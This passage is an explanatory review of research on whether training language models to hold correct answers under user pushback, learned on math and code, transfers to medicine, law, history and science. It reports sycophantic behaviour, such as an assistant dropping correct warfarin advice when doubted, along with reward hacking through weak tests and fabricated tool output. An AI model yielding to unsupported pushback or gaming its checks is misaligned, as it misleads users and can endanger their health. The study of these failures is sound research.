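# Whether resistance to pushback learned on math and code carries over to medicine, law, history and science

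## Holding, conceding and checkable answers

Assistants built on large language models often change an answer when a user disputes it, even if the answer was right. Pushback is a user's message disputing the answer the model has just given. A model holds if it keeps its answer after pushback and concedes if it gives the answer up. Sycophancy is the broader tendency to shift an answer toward what the user seems to want, without evidence for the shift. Developers can train a model to hold right answers and concede wrong ones, most easily in math and code, where a program can be used to check the answers. Users also ask about medicine, law, history and science, where usually no such program exists. The question is whether the training transfers to these fields, meaning that it changes the model's behavior there even though it didn't cover them.

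Suppose a user asks an assistant to add 48, 77 and 136. The assistant answers 261, the user writes "Are you sure?", and the assistant apologizes and changes its answer to 251. A few lines of code can add the numbers, compare both replies with the correct sum and record that the assistant gave up a correct answer.

Now suppose the user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is a good choice for a sore back. The assistant advises against it because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. The user writes "Are you sure?", and the assistant replies that a few days of ibuprofen should be fine. The second answer is worse, but a program has no correct number to compare it with. It could find a warning about the two drugs in a database, but it could not reliably judge whether a paragraph of advice respects that warning, given the dose, the length of treatment and the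 patient's history. A pharmacist could, in perhaps three minutes per reply. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) describes a training setup that produced some 256,000 such exchanges. At three minutes each, checking them would take one pharmacist about six working years.

### The four cases

In both dialogues the model starts out right and the user is wrong. Three other combinations can occur, and each calls for a different response.

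| Model's first answer | User's answer | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Hold |
| Wrong | Right | Concede and adopt the user's answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Concede, but look for a third answer |
| Right | Right | Keep the answer and point out the agreement |

The bottom row covers disputes in which someone attacks the working but arrives at the same result. Abbasloo and Cheng instructed a model to argue against given answers, and when the given answer was already correct, the model's argument still ended on a correct answer 43% of the time.

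A model can score well in one kind of case simply because it behaves the same way in all of them. Before any special training, the open model Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer in 84.1% of cases where it had been wrong and its challenger right, but in only 53.3% of cases where it had been right and the challenger wrong. Google's Gemma-2 9B scored 93.2% and 25.1%. Abbasloo and Cheng interpret these results as near-unconditional surrender. The scores support that interpretation, because a model that weighed the arguments would not do so well in the first kind of case and so badly in the second.

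Training data that leave out some cases can teach a model the wrong rule. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always supplies the correct answer and the model confirms it. Models trained this way also confirm wrong answers. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with models that had tended to repeat the same wrong answer turn after turn. To address this, they trained the models on math problems with the message "Try Again" after every wrong answer and ended the exchange after a right one. The models therefore never had to defend a right answer against pushback in this training.

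### Two rates and their denominators

Bare pushback brings no new evidence or argument; "Are you sure?" is the standard example. Unsupported yielding means giving up a correct answer under bare pushback. Rational updating means correcting a wrong answer once relevant evidence is supplied. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, define a rate for each:

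- Unsupported-yielding rate = correct first answers lost under bare pushback ÷ all correct first answers
- Rational-updating rate = wrong first answers corrected after evidence ÷ all wrong first answers

In Ma and colleagues' examples, a model yields when it correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then switches to "poet" after a bare "are you sure?". It updates when it credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then switches to Max Bruch after reading a reference note. When the researchers presented the same notes as the user's own opinion, the average updating rate fell on all four models they tested, for instance from 60.7% to 53.9% on Llama-3.1-8B.

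Under this definition, any second answer other than the correct one counts as yielding, including a reply that withdraws the first answer without offering another. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that Llama-3.2-1B abandoned its answer without settling on another in 8.2% of exchanges, compared with 1.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Other papers use different terms. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, reports a cave rate and a correction rate. Lee challenged the model without giving it any new information, so the correction rate reflects answers it fixed by reasoning again, not rational updating.

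The cave rate is a share of correct first answers and the correction rate is a share of wrong ones, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether pushback helped. Lee instead calculates the change in accuracy as (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, where *a* is the share of first answers that are correct, *k* is the cave rate and *c* is the correction rate. OLMo-2 7B, an open model, answered 76.6% of a set of school science questions correctly, then caved on 12.8% of its right answers and corrected 36.8% of its wrong ones. Per hundred questions, that is 9.8 right answers lost and 8.6 wrong answers corrected. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points (within the margin of error for 500 questions), even though the correction rate was almost three times the cave rate.

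### How training with a checking program works

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score whole responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and sets the reward instead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in math as typical checks. RLVR avoids the reward model's errors in judging what people prefer, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it applies only where a program or tool can verify the output objectively, and that even there it usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

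Ordinary RLVR stops after one answer. To train behavior under pushback, developers add a second turn:

1. The training program draws a question together with its reference label, the answer that training treats as correct. For the sum above the label is 261.
2. The model gives a first answer.
3. Simulated pushback follows. It may be a stock phrase. In Abbasloo and Cheng's version the same model writes the strongest case it can against its own answer, without seeing the label, so the objection is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.
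4. The model reads the objection and gives a second answer. Abbasloo and Cheng also make it rule first on whether the objector's answer is correct.
5. The checking program compares the answers with the label.
6. The result sets the reward, and the update follows. Abbasloo and Cheng run eight attempts at each question and push the model toward those that beat the group's average.

Much depends on step 6. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model attempt each problem twice, with no objector, and added a bonus proportional to the change in correctness between attempts. Fixing a wrong answer raised the reward, and spoiling a right one lowered it sharply. Abbasloo and Cheng penalize two failures equally, giving up a right answer and refusing a valid correction. Their published weights imply that a model that starts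 out right earns 2.4 for rejecting a wrong objection and 0.5 for accepting it and switching, while a model that starts out wrong earns 1.4 for accepting a correct objection and −0.5 for rejecting it. The program can reward holding or conceding according to who is right only because it has the label.

The extra turn seems necessary. In a comparison run that rewarded only the first answer, first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, but the share of correct answers the model gave up when challenged also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%. Results from models trained only to answer math questions are therefore weak evidence about models trained to hold their math answers under pushback, and vice versa.

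Abbasloo and Cheng's experiment does not directly test transfer out of math and code. They drew their questions from eight datasets that mixed competition math and code with general knowledge and science, so their results cannot isolate what math and code contributed. Every question also had a label, and they leave open whether the same signal can be built where nobody can check whether an answer is correct.

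### What "uncheckable" means

A checkable task is one whose answers a program can grade easily and reliably. An uncheckable claim can still be true or false, but it has no grader that works at the scale of training. For example, clinical studies can establish whether taking warfarin and ibuprofen together causes more bleeding, but that doesn't make free-text advice about the combination any easier for a program to grade.

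Answers differ in how reliably a program can check them. A sum is among the most checkable, since the program can compute the answer itself. Code with tests comes next. The program can run the code, but as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a solution can exploit weak tests and pass without being correct. A medical exam question with an answer key comes after that. The program only has to match a letter, but it is checking agreement with whoever wrote the key, so any error in the key also makes the reward wrong.

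An open diagnosis, where the model reads a case description and writes what it thinks is wrong, has no answer key. A biopsy or six months of follow-up may reveal the true answer, but too late and for too few patients to guide training. A contested reading of a statute is harder to check. A court may eventually settle it, but until then competent lawyers argue both sides, and legal philosophers disagree about whether a right answer exists before the ruling. A disputed historical cause, such as how much the naval race between Britain and Germany contributed to the First World War, is the hardest to check. Documents can rule out some accounts, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the naval race.

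A question's place on this scale depends more on its form than on its subject. History includes dates that a program can look up, and medicine includes thousands of exam items. Ma and colleagues, Lee, and Abbasloo and Cheng all scored questions with known answers, because neither rate can be computed without them. A study that reports holding "in medicine" on exam items has tested the middle of the scale, and extending its result to open diagnosis remains an inference.

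### Measuring how much carries over

The measure of transfer is the share of the gain in math that appears in another field:

- Transfer = percentage-point fall in unsupported yielding in the other field ÷ percentage-point fall in math

In an invented example, training on math pushback lowers the yielding rate in math from 40% to 10%, a fall of 30 points. In medicine, which the training did not include, the rate falls from 45% to 33%, or 12 points. The fall in medicine is 40% of the fall in math, so 40% of the effect carried over. A ratio of zero would mean no transfer, and a negative ratio would mean that training on math made the model yield more in medicine.

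Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, built a similar ratio, the Transferability Index, for plain accuracy without pushback. They divide relative gains, which are gains as a fraction of the starting score. On the invented numbers this makes little difference, giving 36% instead of 40%, but relative gains can be very misleading when a starting score is low. One of their models reached an index of 741.5%, while a model that had improved much more in math reached 79.6%. Nearly all of the 741.5% came from a single planning benchmark, on which the base model scored 10.7% and the trained one 69.3%. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) warns of the same sensitivity and, as a check, reports a ratio of raw gains, the form used above.

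Percentage points can also mislead, because a field where the yielding rate starts at 8% cannot show a 30-point fall. The ratio means little when the gain in math is tiny, so the underlying rates should appear alongside it. Samples need to be large as well. If each medical rate in the example comes from a separate sample of 200 initially correct answers, the 12-point fall has a margin of error of about 9.5 points either way. Transfer could then be anything from 8% to 72%, even if the math figures were exact.

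The worst flaw is that a model can score perfectly by ignoring every objection. Its yielding would fall from 40% to zero in math and from 45% to zero in medicine, for a transfer of 113%, but it would never again accept a correction. Rational updating therefore has to be measured alongside yielding in both fields. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure, yielding on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, but rational updating fell by 53.7 points, or 48.9 when the evidence came as the user's own claim. Even with its equal penalties, Abbasloo and Cheng's method made Qwen3-8B worse at conceding. The model went from 53.3% to 88.9% where holding was right, but from 84.1% to 53.3% where conceding was right. Its final answers still improved overall because more of its initial answers were right than wrong, but they could get worse in a field where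 the model is more often wrong.

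## The case that resistance learned on checkable tasks carries over

The argument for transfer is that models give up right answers because of a general tendency to agree with users, whatever the topic. Training models to resist pushback on math and code weakens that tendency, so they should also keep their right answers in medicine, law, history and science.

On this view, the assistant that changed 261 to 251 and the assistant that reversed its advice on ibuprofen failed for the same reason. Neither user offered evidence of a mistake, and both assistants changed their answers in response to the user's doubt. If training on sums removes that habit, the advice about ibuprofen should improve too, even though no program graded any medical advice.

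No published experiment appears to have trained a model on math or code alone to hold correct answers under pushback and concede wrong ones, then measured both behaviors in medicine, law, history and science. The closest studies train a model to agree with users rather than to hold its answers, mix several fields in training, or include only users who are right. They still provide evidence on parts of the argument.

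### One tendency or several

When a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have missed the error, or it may have registered the error and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tried to find out which by examining attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. Pandey measured how much each head's output changed when a user's stated belief was wrong instead of right, then used different questions to measure how much it differed between true and false statements with no user involved. Across twelve open models from five companies, between 40% and 87% of the most responsive heads were the same in both measurements (median 67%). In Gemma-2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 matched, compared with about one expected by chance.

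Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2 2B. The model's rate of agreeing with false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads seem to matter for resisting the user but not for knowing the answer. The questions were general trivia, so the mechanism probably isn't specific to one subject, which the argument for transfer requires.

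A shared error signal doesn't guarantee transfer, however, because training has to change how the model uses the signal, and that change could differ between fields. Pandey trained two models on 1,000 pairs of trivia replies to make them resist false beliefs. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2 2B. The error signal hardly changed, since a simple classifier that had learned to detect sycophancy from the model's internal state recognized false statements about as well as before. These results show that training can reduce agreement on trivia, but they don't show that training on trivia would reduce it for drug interactions.

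When users sought agreement on opinions (contested claims with no factual answer), many of the same heads responded, but their output was almost unrelated to the error signal. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between agreeing with a false belief and judging a false statement. The warfarin question has an answer the model may have learned, but a dispute over how much the naval race contributed to the First World War may work more like an opinion. If so, resistance learned from training on facts might not carry over to the least checkable questions.

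All of Pandey's tests also put the user's belief in the opening message, and pushback after an answer may involve something else. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five open families, saved at successive points in training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and usually then train it on people's preferences between replies.

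The base models already moved toward claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's did. Bare pushback ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") had much less effect, and the three base models with usable results mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even on questions where both had been equally sure. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions where they had been least sure, and still gave up between 6% and 52% on the fifth where they had been most sure.

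Models therefore have at least two tendencies: deference to a claim in the prompt, which comes from learning to predict text, and giving way in conversation, which comes from later training. This partly supports the transfer argument, because a conversational habit that developers added late may be easier to remove and has no obvious reason to be tied to a subject. But it also makes experiments that put the user's belief in the opening message weaker evidence about pushback than they seem. The results also don't show that the conversational habit is equally strong in every subject. One of the question sets covers 57 subjects, including medicine, law and history, but the main results pool them.

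### What training on checkable tasks changes

A model can become less likely to change its answer in two ways: the user's message can have less influence on it, or it can start out with a stronger preference for its own answer. Yao and colleagues separate these with two quantities:

- Lead = log(probability of the model's answer ÷ probability of the user's answer), before the user's suggestion
- Push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

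The model switches to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In an invented example, a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the user's answer 5%. The lead is the natural logarithm of 90/5, or about 2.9, so a suggestion with a push of 2 does not change the answer. On a second question, the probabilities are 60% and 30%, so the lead is only about 0.7 and the same suggestion makes the model switch.

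In the five families, training after the base stage made the typical lead about 2 to 20 times as large. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets, so the models became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

The argument for transfer requires that training make objections themselves less able to sway the model. If training on math pushback mainly makes a model surer of its math answers, it will yield less often to unsupported objections in math, but a medical answer it is still unsure of will be as easy to overturn as before. Abbasloo and Cheng's training on objections clearly made models hold their answers more often, but we can't tell from holding rates alone whether objections had less effect or the models became surer of their answers.

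The evidence on ordinary RLVR, which includes no pushback, is less favorable. OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 are open model families with a version released after each training step, the last of which is RLVR. Yao and colleagues found that OLMo-2 gave up correct answers under bare pushback more often after each step, including RLVR. In Tülu-3, the rate was highest after fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training lowered it. The OLMo-2 result agrees with Abbasloo and Cheng's comparison run, in which rewarding only the first answer made yielding more common.

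Comparisons of finished models suggest that resistance does carry over. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which measures how soon a model gives way under pressure over several turns and how often it changes sides. They tested 17 models in three settings, including debates and questions with false premises. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, generally held their positions longer than ordinary chat models. Developers train many reasoning models with RLVR on math and code, and these conversations were not math or code problems, so the result looks like transfer.

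However, finished models may differ in base model, size, example conversations and preference data as well as in RLVR. Some reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written working, with no RLVR of their own. A reasoning model also writes more before each reply, which might help it detect an empty objection even if its tendency to agree has not changed.

The other differences between models can have large effects. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same base weights, and neither is a reasoning model, but Pandey found that the older one agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5% of the time. The drop came from changes to the later training, though it isn't clear which ones.

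To isolate the effect of RLVR, researchers would have to take one model, run only the RLVR stage, and test the model before and after with the same amount of written reasoning. A control run of equal length on other material would show whether any further training has the same effect. The OLMo-2 versions released after each training stage come closest to this test, and yielding to pushback rose in that comparison. But Yao and colleagues had the models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so their result may not apply to models that reason before answering.

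### A habit of agreeing that spread from math to medicine

The closest thing to a transfer experiment trained a model to agree with users rather than resist pushback. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in *Selective Generalization* (2025). The user proposed an answer in some problems and only asked for one in others. Every proposed answer was correct, as in the similar training set described earlier.

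Azarbal and colleagues then counted how often the model confirmed a false statement, using only questions it answered correctly when asked directly. Confirmations rose on greatest-common-divisor problems, other math, capital cities and medical advice. They were more frequent on other math than on capital cities and medical advice. The researchers used six training runs and report wide margins of error, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

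The best support for the transfer argument comes from a model that learned a way of responding to users' claims from math alone and showed the same behavior in medicine, where it had no training. The behavior dropped off outside math, which suggests that it carried over only partly.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 training examples in which the user always proposed an answer. They also trained versions with an extra instruction in each prompt, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct," and left it out when testing. Most of these instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers, both on greatest-common-divisor problems and on tasks outside the training. They propose that when a prompt already asks for agreement, there is less need for training to make agreement the model's default. The method is fragile, since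 changing "Behave" to "Respond" in that instruction made it much less effective.

What a model learns from a set of replies therefore depends on the prompts that accompany them. The same may be true when a model is trained to keep its answers under pushback. A developer who rewards a model for standing by its math answers could be teaching it to resist empty objections in general, or only when the conversation looks like arithmetic. Both habits would earn the same reward on math problems, so the developer could not tell from the training scores which one the model had learned.

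A habit of agreeing may also carry over to new fields more easily than good judgment about when to keep an answer. A model can agree with any statement without knowing the subject, but to keep only its correct answers, it has to tell correct from incorrect in the new field. The greatest-common-divisor results suggest that the kind of resistance that would carry over most easily is the opposite extreme, rejecting every objection.

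Azarbal and colleagues also tested whether resistance would spread. They added examples in which the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities, hoping to stop the math training from making the model habitually agree. Simply mixing them in was not enough. On greatest-common-divisor problems, only corrections to greatest-common-divisor answers worked, so resistance taught in one field did not carry over to another. This was a hard test, though, because the same training run was also teaching the model to agree with every answer a user proposed in math.

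### Math conversations tested on other tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained models only on math conversations and then tested them on code, database queries and summaries. They cut grade-school word problems into pieces. In one version, the user supplied the conditions one at a time. In the other, the user first gave a full problem with wrong numbers and then corrected them.

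Before training, the models often stuck to their earlier reasoning despite the new information, which Chen and colleagues call contextual inertia. They used GPT-4o to trace the source of wrong final answers, and it attributed more than 70% of them to the tested model's own earlier replies. Contextual inertia is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, because the model keeps an answer that the user has given it good reason to drop.

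The training reward had two parts. The first came from a program that checked the final answer against the label. The second measured how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply if it had received the complete, correct problem in one message. The researchers selected conversations in which the model did better with the full problem than with the pieces, so that its replies to the full problem could serve as a guide.

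The table below shows the share of tasks each model solved when the user supplied the conditions one at a time. Transfer is the gain in code divided by the gain in math.

| Model | Math, before and after | Code, before and after | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3%, 71.5% | 22.0%, 25.6% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8%, 85.7% | 31.2%, 35.0% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0%, 64.9% | 14.0%, 20.5% | 36% |
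| Qwen3-4B | 77.2%, 90.3% | 37.0%, 55.2% | 139% |

All four models improved at code without any code in their training, but how much carried over varied greatly. For the two Qwen2.5 models, the gain in code was about a sixth of the gain in math. Qwen3-4B gained more in code than in math, partly because it had less room to improve in math.

Summaries are the least checkable of the tasks, since a document has many acceptable summaries. Chen and colleagues scored them by how much of the important content they covered. The score rose for three of the four models, for example from 0.555 to 0.632 for Qwen3-4B. It fell from 0.446 to 0.441 for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B.

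When the reward was only the program's check, as in RLVR, all four models gained less in code than they did with the two-part reward. Qwen2.5-3B's code score fell from 22.0% to 19.0%, even though its math score rose to 63.6%. So a model can learn to handle math conversations from a checking program without getting better at similar conversations about code.

Every later user message in these conversations either adds a true condition or corrects a real error, so the training rewards a model for using what the user says and never for keeping a correct answer when the user is mistaken. The study is therefore evidence that a form of rational updating can carry over from math, but it provides little evidence about whether resistance to mistaken pushback does. A model that had learned to trust the latest message would do well on all these tests and would probably give way to "Are you sure?".

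### New wording and new kinds of pressure

Resistance can weaken even when the subject stays the same. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called SMART. The model first explores many lines of reasoning about a question, branching more where it is less certain how to continue. Reinforcement learning then rewards each step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, and rewards the complete line of reasoning for ending on that answer.

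Both rewards need reference labels, and the questions come from several fields, so this doesn't test transfer from math. But Beigi and colleagues checked whether resistance persists when the wording of the objection or the kind of pressure changes. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave correct answers in three tests. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is the closest of their methods to RLVR because they used it with a reward for the final answer only.

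| Training | Objection worded as in training | Reworded objection | Wrong claim in the question, after training on objections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | Not reported | 6.8% |
| GRPO | 36.6% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| SMART | 51.6% | 38.9% | 35.2% |

The objection was changed from "I don't think that's right, are you sure" to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect". If the untrained model would also have scored about 12% on the new wording, SMART kept 68% of its gain and GRPO kept only 18%. Patients don't word their objections the way math students do, so to carry over to medicine, resistance learned on math would have to survive at least this much change in wording as well as the change in subject.

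SMART made models resist pushback without making them reject whatever users said. Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Depending on the base model, models trained with SMART accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of these corrections, while models trained with GRPO accepted between 35.9% and 50.2%. Models that were only told to think step by step accepted between 60.9% and 75.2%, but they gave far fewer correct answers than SMART-trained models when users objected.

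An earlier study, *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2023), did test questions without right answers. Its training examples, built from public language datasets, each paired a claim whose label was known with a user's opinion that gave no clue to whether the claim was true. The model had to judge the claim and ignore the opinion. After this training, models followed the user's stated view less often, including on political and philosophical questions that have no correct label.

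That result supports the transfer argument, but it doesn't cover pushback, because the users stated their views before the model answered. Beigi and colleagues later trained Llama 2 on the same kind of data. Its accuracy rose from 6.8% to 20.1% on questions containing a wrong claim, but fell from 12.4% to 8.2% when the user objected after an answer. The trained model also accepted only 35.2% of valid corrections. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that deference to a claim and backing down in conversation have different origins.

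Resisting wrong claims in a question and resisting objections to an answer are not completely separate. A model trained with SMART only on questions containing wrong claims scored 31.6% when users objected to its answers. A model fine-tuned on the reasoning SMART had collected, with no reinforcement learning, scored 27.1%. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to come from learning to reason through the user's claim, and relatively little from reinforcement learning.

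## The case that it stays with math and code

The argument for transfer depends on math pushback training making a model less inclined to agree with users. But the checking program only compares answers with labels, and a model can improve its answers without becoming less agreeable. It could learn to redo its calculation when a user objects, or to keep its answer when a conversation looks like math. If the training challenges only wrong answers, it could learn that an objection means it has made a mistake. Each habit can raise the model's training score, but none would make it stand by good advice about warfarin when a user objects.

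### What each habit predicts in medicine

A model can check its answer to 48 + 77 + 136 by adding the numbers again, because the question contains everything it needs. If it gets 261 again, it has a good reason to keep its answer. It can't check a recalled fact this way. The year of the Treaty of Utrecht, 1713, can't be calculated, and a second attempt to recall it draws on the same memory as the first. Many medical answers look like reasoning but depend on recall. A model could argue that warfarin slows clotting, that ibuprofen interferes with platelets and irritates the stomach, and that the two together should therefore cause more bleeding, but every step of that argument is a recalled fact.

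A model that had learned to recompute would therefore improve on only some medical questions. If a doctor asks how much paracetamol to give an 18-kilogram child at 15 milligrams per kilogram, the model can check its answer of 270 milligrams by multiplying again. The table shows how a model with each habit would be expected to respond if the user writes "Are you sure?" after a right answer.

| What the model learned from math pushback | Dose calculation, in plain words | Recalled drug interaction |
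|---|---|---|
| To resist empty objections in general | Holds more often | Holds more often |
| To redo the calculation | Holds more often | No change |
| To hold when the text looks like math | Little change | No change |
| To treat any challenge as a sign of error | Yields more often | Yields more often |

A single average for "medicine" would mix the two kinds of question and hide the differences.

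The prediction about recomputing rests on argument rather than experiment, and its closest support comes from an arithmetic game. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. One of their training sets held 20,000 solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, with the dead ends, backtracking and checks left in. After this training, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% on coding problems, from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 61.8% to 65.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that draws heavily on knowledge. Countdown contains no science or code, so the model had presumably learned a way of working. That would help it redo a calculation after an objection, but it wouldn't supply a fact the model can't recall.

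Recomputing also protects an answer only if the model checks its work, and ordinary RLVR may not teach that. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) began the model's solution to each of 100 competition problems with one wrong step. One such step gave each angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, which makes 252 degrees for seven sides instead of about 129. The untuned Qwen3-4B solved 20% of these problems. After reinforcement learning on problems without planted errors it solved 19%, and a version also trained on planted errors solved 24%.

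Training on clean math brought no visible gain in recovering from errors. Amjith and colleagues go further and conclude that ordinary training may make models more susceptible to misleading reasoning. But the drop from 20% to 19% is a difference of one problem, and the standard error is about four points, so the true effect could easily be zero or a small improvement. The wrong step was also presented as the model's own reasoning, and a model might treat the same mistake differently if it came from a user.

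### Training that challenges only wrong answers

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 math questions, allowing between one and five attempts at each. After a wrong answer, the model received a message that the answer was wrong and that it should try again, while a right answer ended the conversation. A right answer on any attempt earned one point, and a wrong answer in the proper format lost half a point. On five math benchmarks, a second attempt raised the model's accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%. A model trained on single answers gained much less from its second attempt, going from 42.3% to 43.2%.

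Liu and colleagues' "Try Again" training follows the same rule and adds a penalty for repetition, equal to a fixed weight times (1 − different answers ÷ turns). The penalty is 80% of the weight for five identical answers and zero for five different ones. They had good reason to discourage repetition, because after ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, their model gave the same wrong answer in all five turns in about 70% of the cases it failed.

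They attribute this stubbornness to the model's answers becoming more concentrated. If a model ignores the user's message and simply answers again, the chance that it repeats its answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible answers. For three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, that chance is 38%. If training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10% on two answers, the chance rises to 82%. If a model holds firm only because it has become surer of its math answers, that firmness wouldn't carry over to medicine.

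In multi-attempt training, every challenge follows a wrong answer, so the best response is always to drop the answer and find another. Outside training, users also challenge right answers, and following this rule can make a model much less accurate. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly and the user writes "Are you sure?" after every answer. If the model always switches, it loses all 80 right answers and can fix at most 20 wrong ones.

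This problem can't show up in the published scores, because the tests also stop at the first right answer. Liu and colleagues count a question as solved if any of five answers is right. By that measure, "Try Again" training on math alone seemed to help in many other subjects. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects that include medicine, law and history, Qwen2.5-3B solved 75.2% of questions before training, 66.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning on math and 85.2% after "Try Again" training.

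However, MMLU questions have four options. A model that picks a new option after each "Try Again" will reach the right one by the fourth attempt, whatever it knows, and five independent random guesses would succeed 76% of the time. Some of the gain on MMLU may therefore come from transferring the wrong habit, switching answers whenever challenged. Eliminating options can't explain all of the improvement, since the model also scored 26.6% on HotpotQA, which has no options, compared with 19.5% after ordinary training.

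This worry may not apply to all training on math pushback, for two reasons. First, the program's message in Chung and colleagues' setup is a flat statement that the answer is wrong, and it is always true, so a model might learn to believe such statements without learning to give way to "Are you sure?". Second, and more importantly, developers can avoid the problem by challenging right answers too, as Abbasloo and Cheng did. Kumar and colleagues likewise gave their model a second attempt whether or not the first was right. As Chung and colleagues point out, a model trained this way may learn to copy its first answer every time, and Kumar and colleagues' method needed a careful two-stage procedure to prevent that.

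### Habits that depend on how a prompt looks

Math conversations look distinctive, with numbers, equations and often a boxed final answer, and models learn to associate habits with such features. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behavior in released models to the datasets that developers combine in training. Each dataset has quirks of wording and format unrelated to what it should teach. In one of Tülu-3's math datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other math sets. 65% of the responses there use sympy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu-3 can't run sympy, so it sometimes makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to math problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

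The habit survived Tülu-3's RLVR stage on math, even though it led to wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will drop an association with format.

A change of format can also stop a model from working through a problem. Tülu-3's data include extraction tasks that use headings such as "Context:" and have very short answers. When Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions in that style, without asking for short answers, the model's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. A model that recomputes its answer when challenged on a math problem might likewise reply in one line when the conversation resembles a different kind of task.

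The case closest to pushback involves a dataset of about 11,000 examples that teach Tülu-3 to contradict users when they are wrong. Around 250 of them reject false claims about inventions, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model correctly rejects these claims, but it also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked a question of the same form, because it learned to reject that type of question rather than the error.

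Training on math pushback could go wrong in the same two ways. The model might give in to pushback in a medical conversation because the text looks different from its math training, and it might reject valid corrections in math because they look like the mistaken objections it trained on. However, Murray and colleagues tested only single replies and traced the habits to example responses, not to reinforcement learning.

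Instructions can limit a habit as well. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how far habits spread beyond the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. They taught two models four behaviors under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. One behavior was mentioning goblins, and another was the agreement with users' greatest-common-divisor answers that had spread to medical advice in the earlier experiments. For each model they calculated how narrow the habit was:

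- Narrowness = rate of the behavior under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

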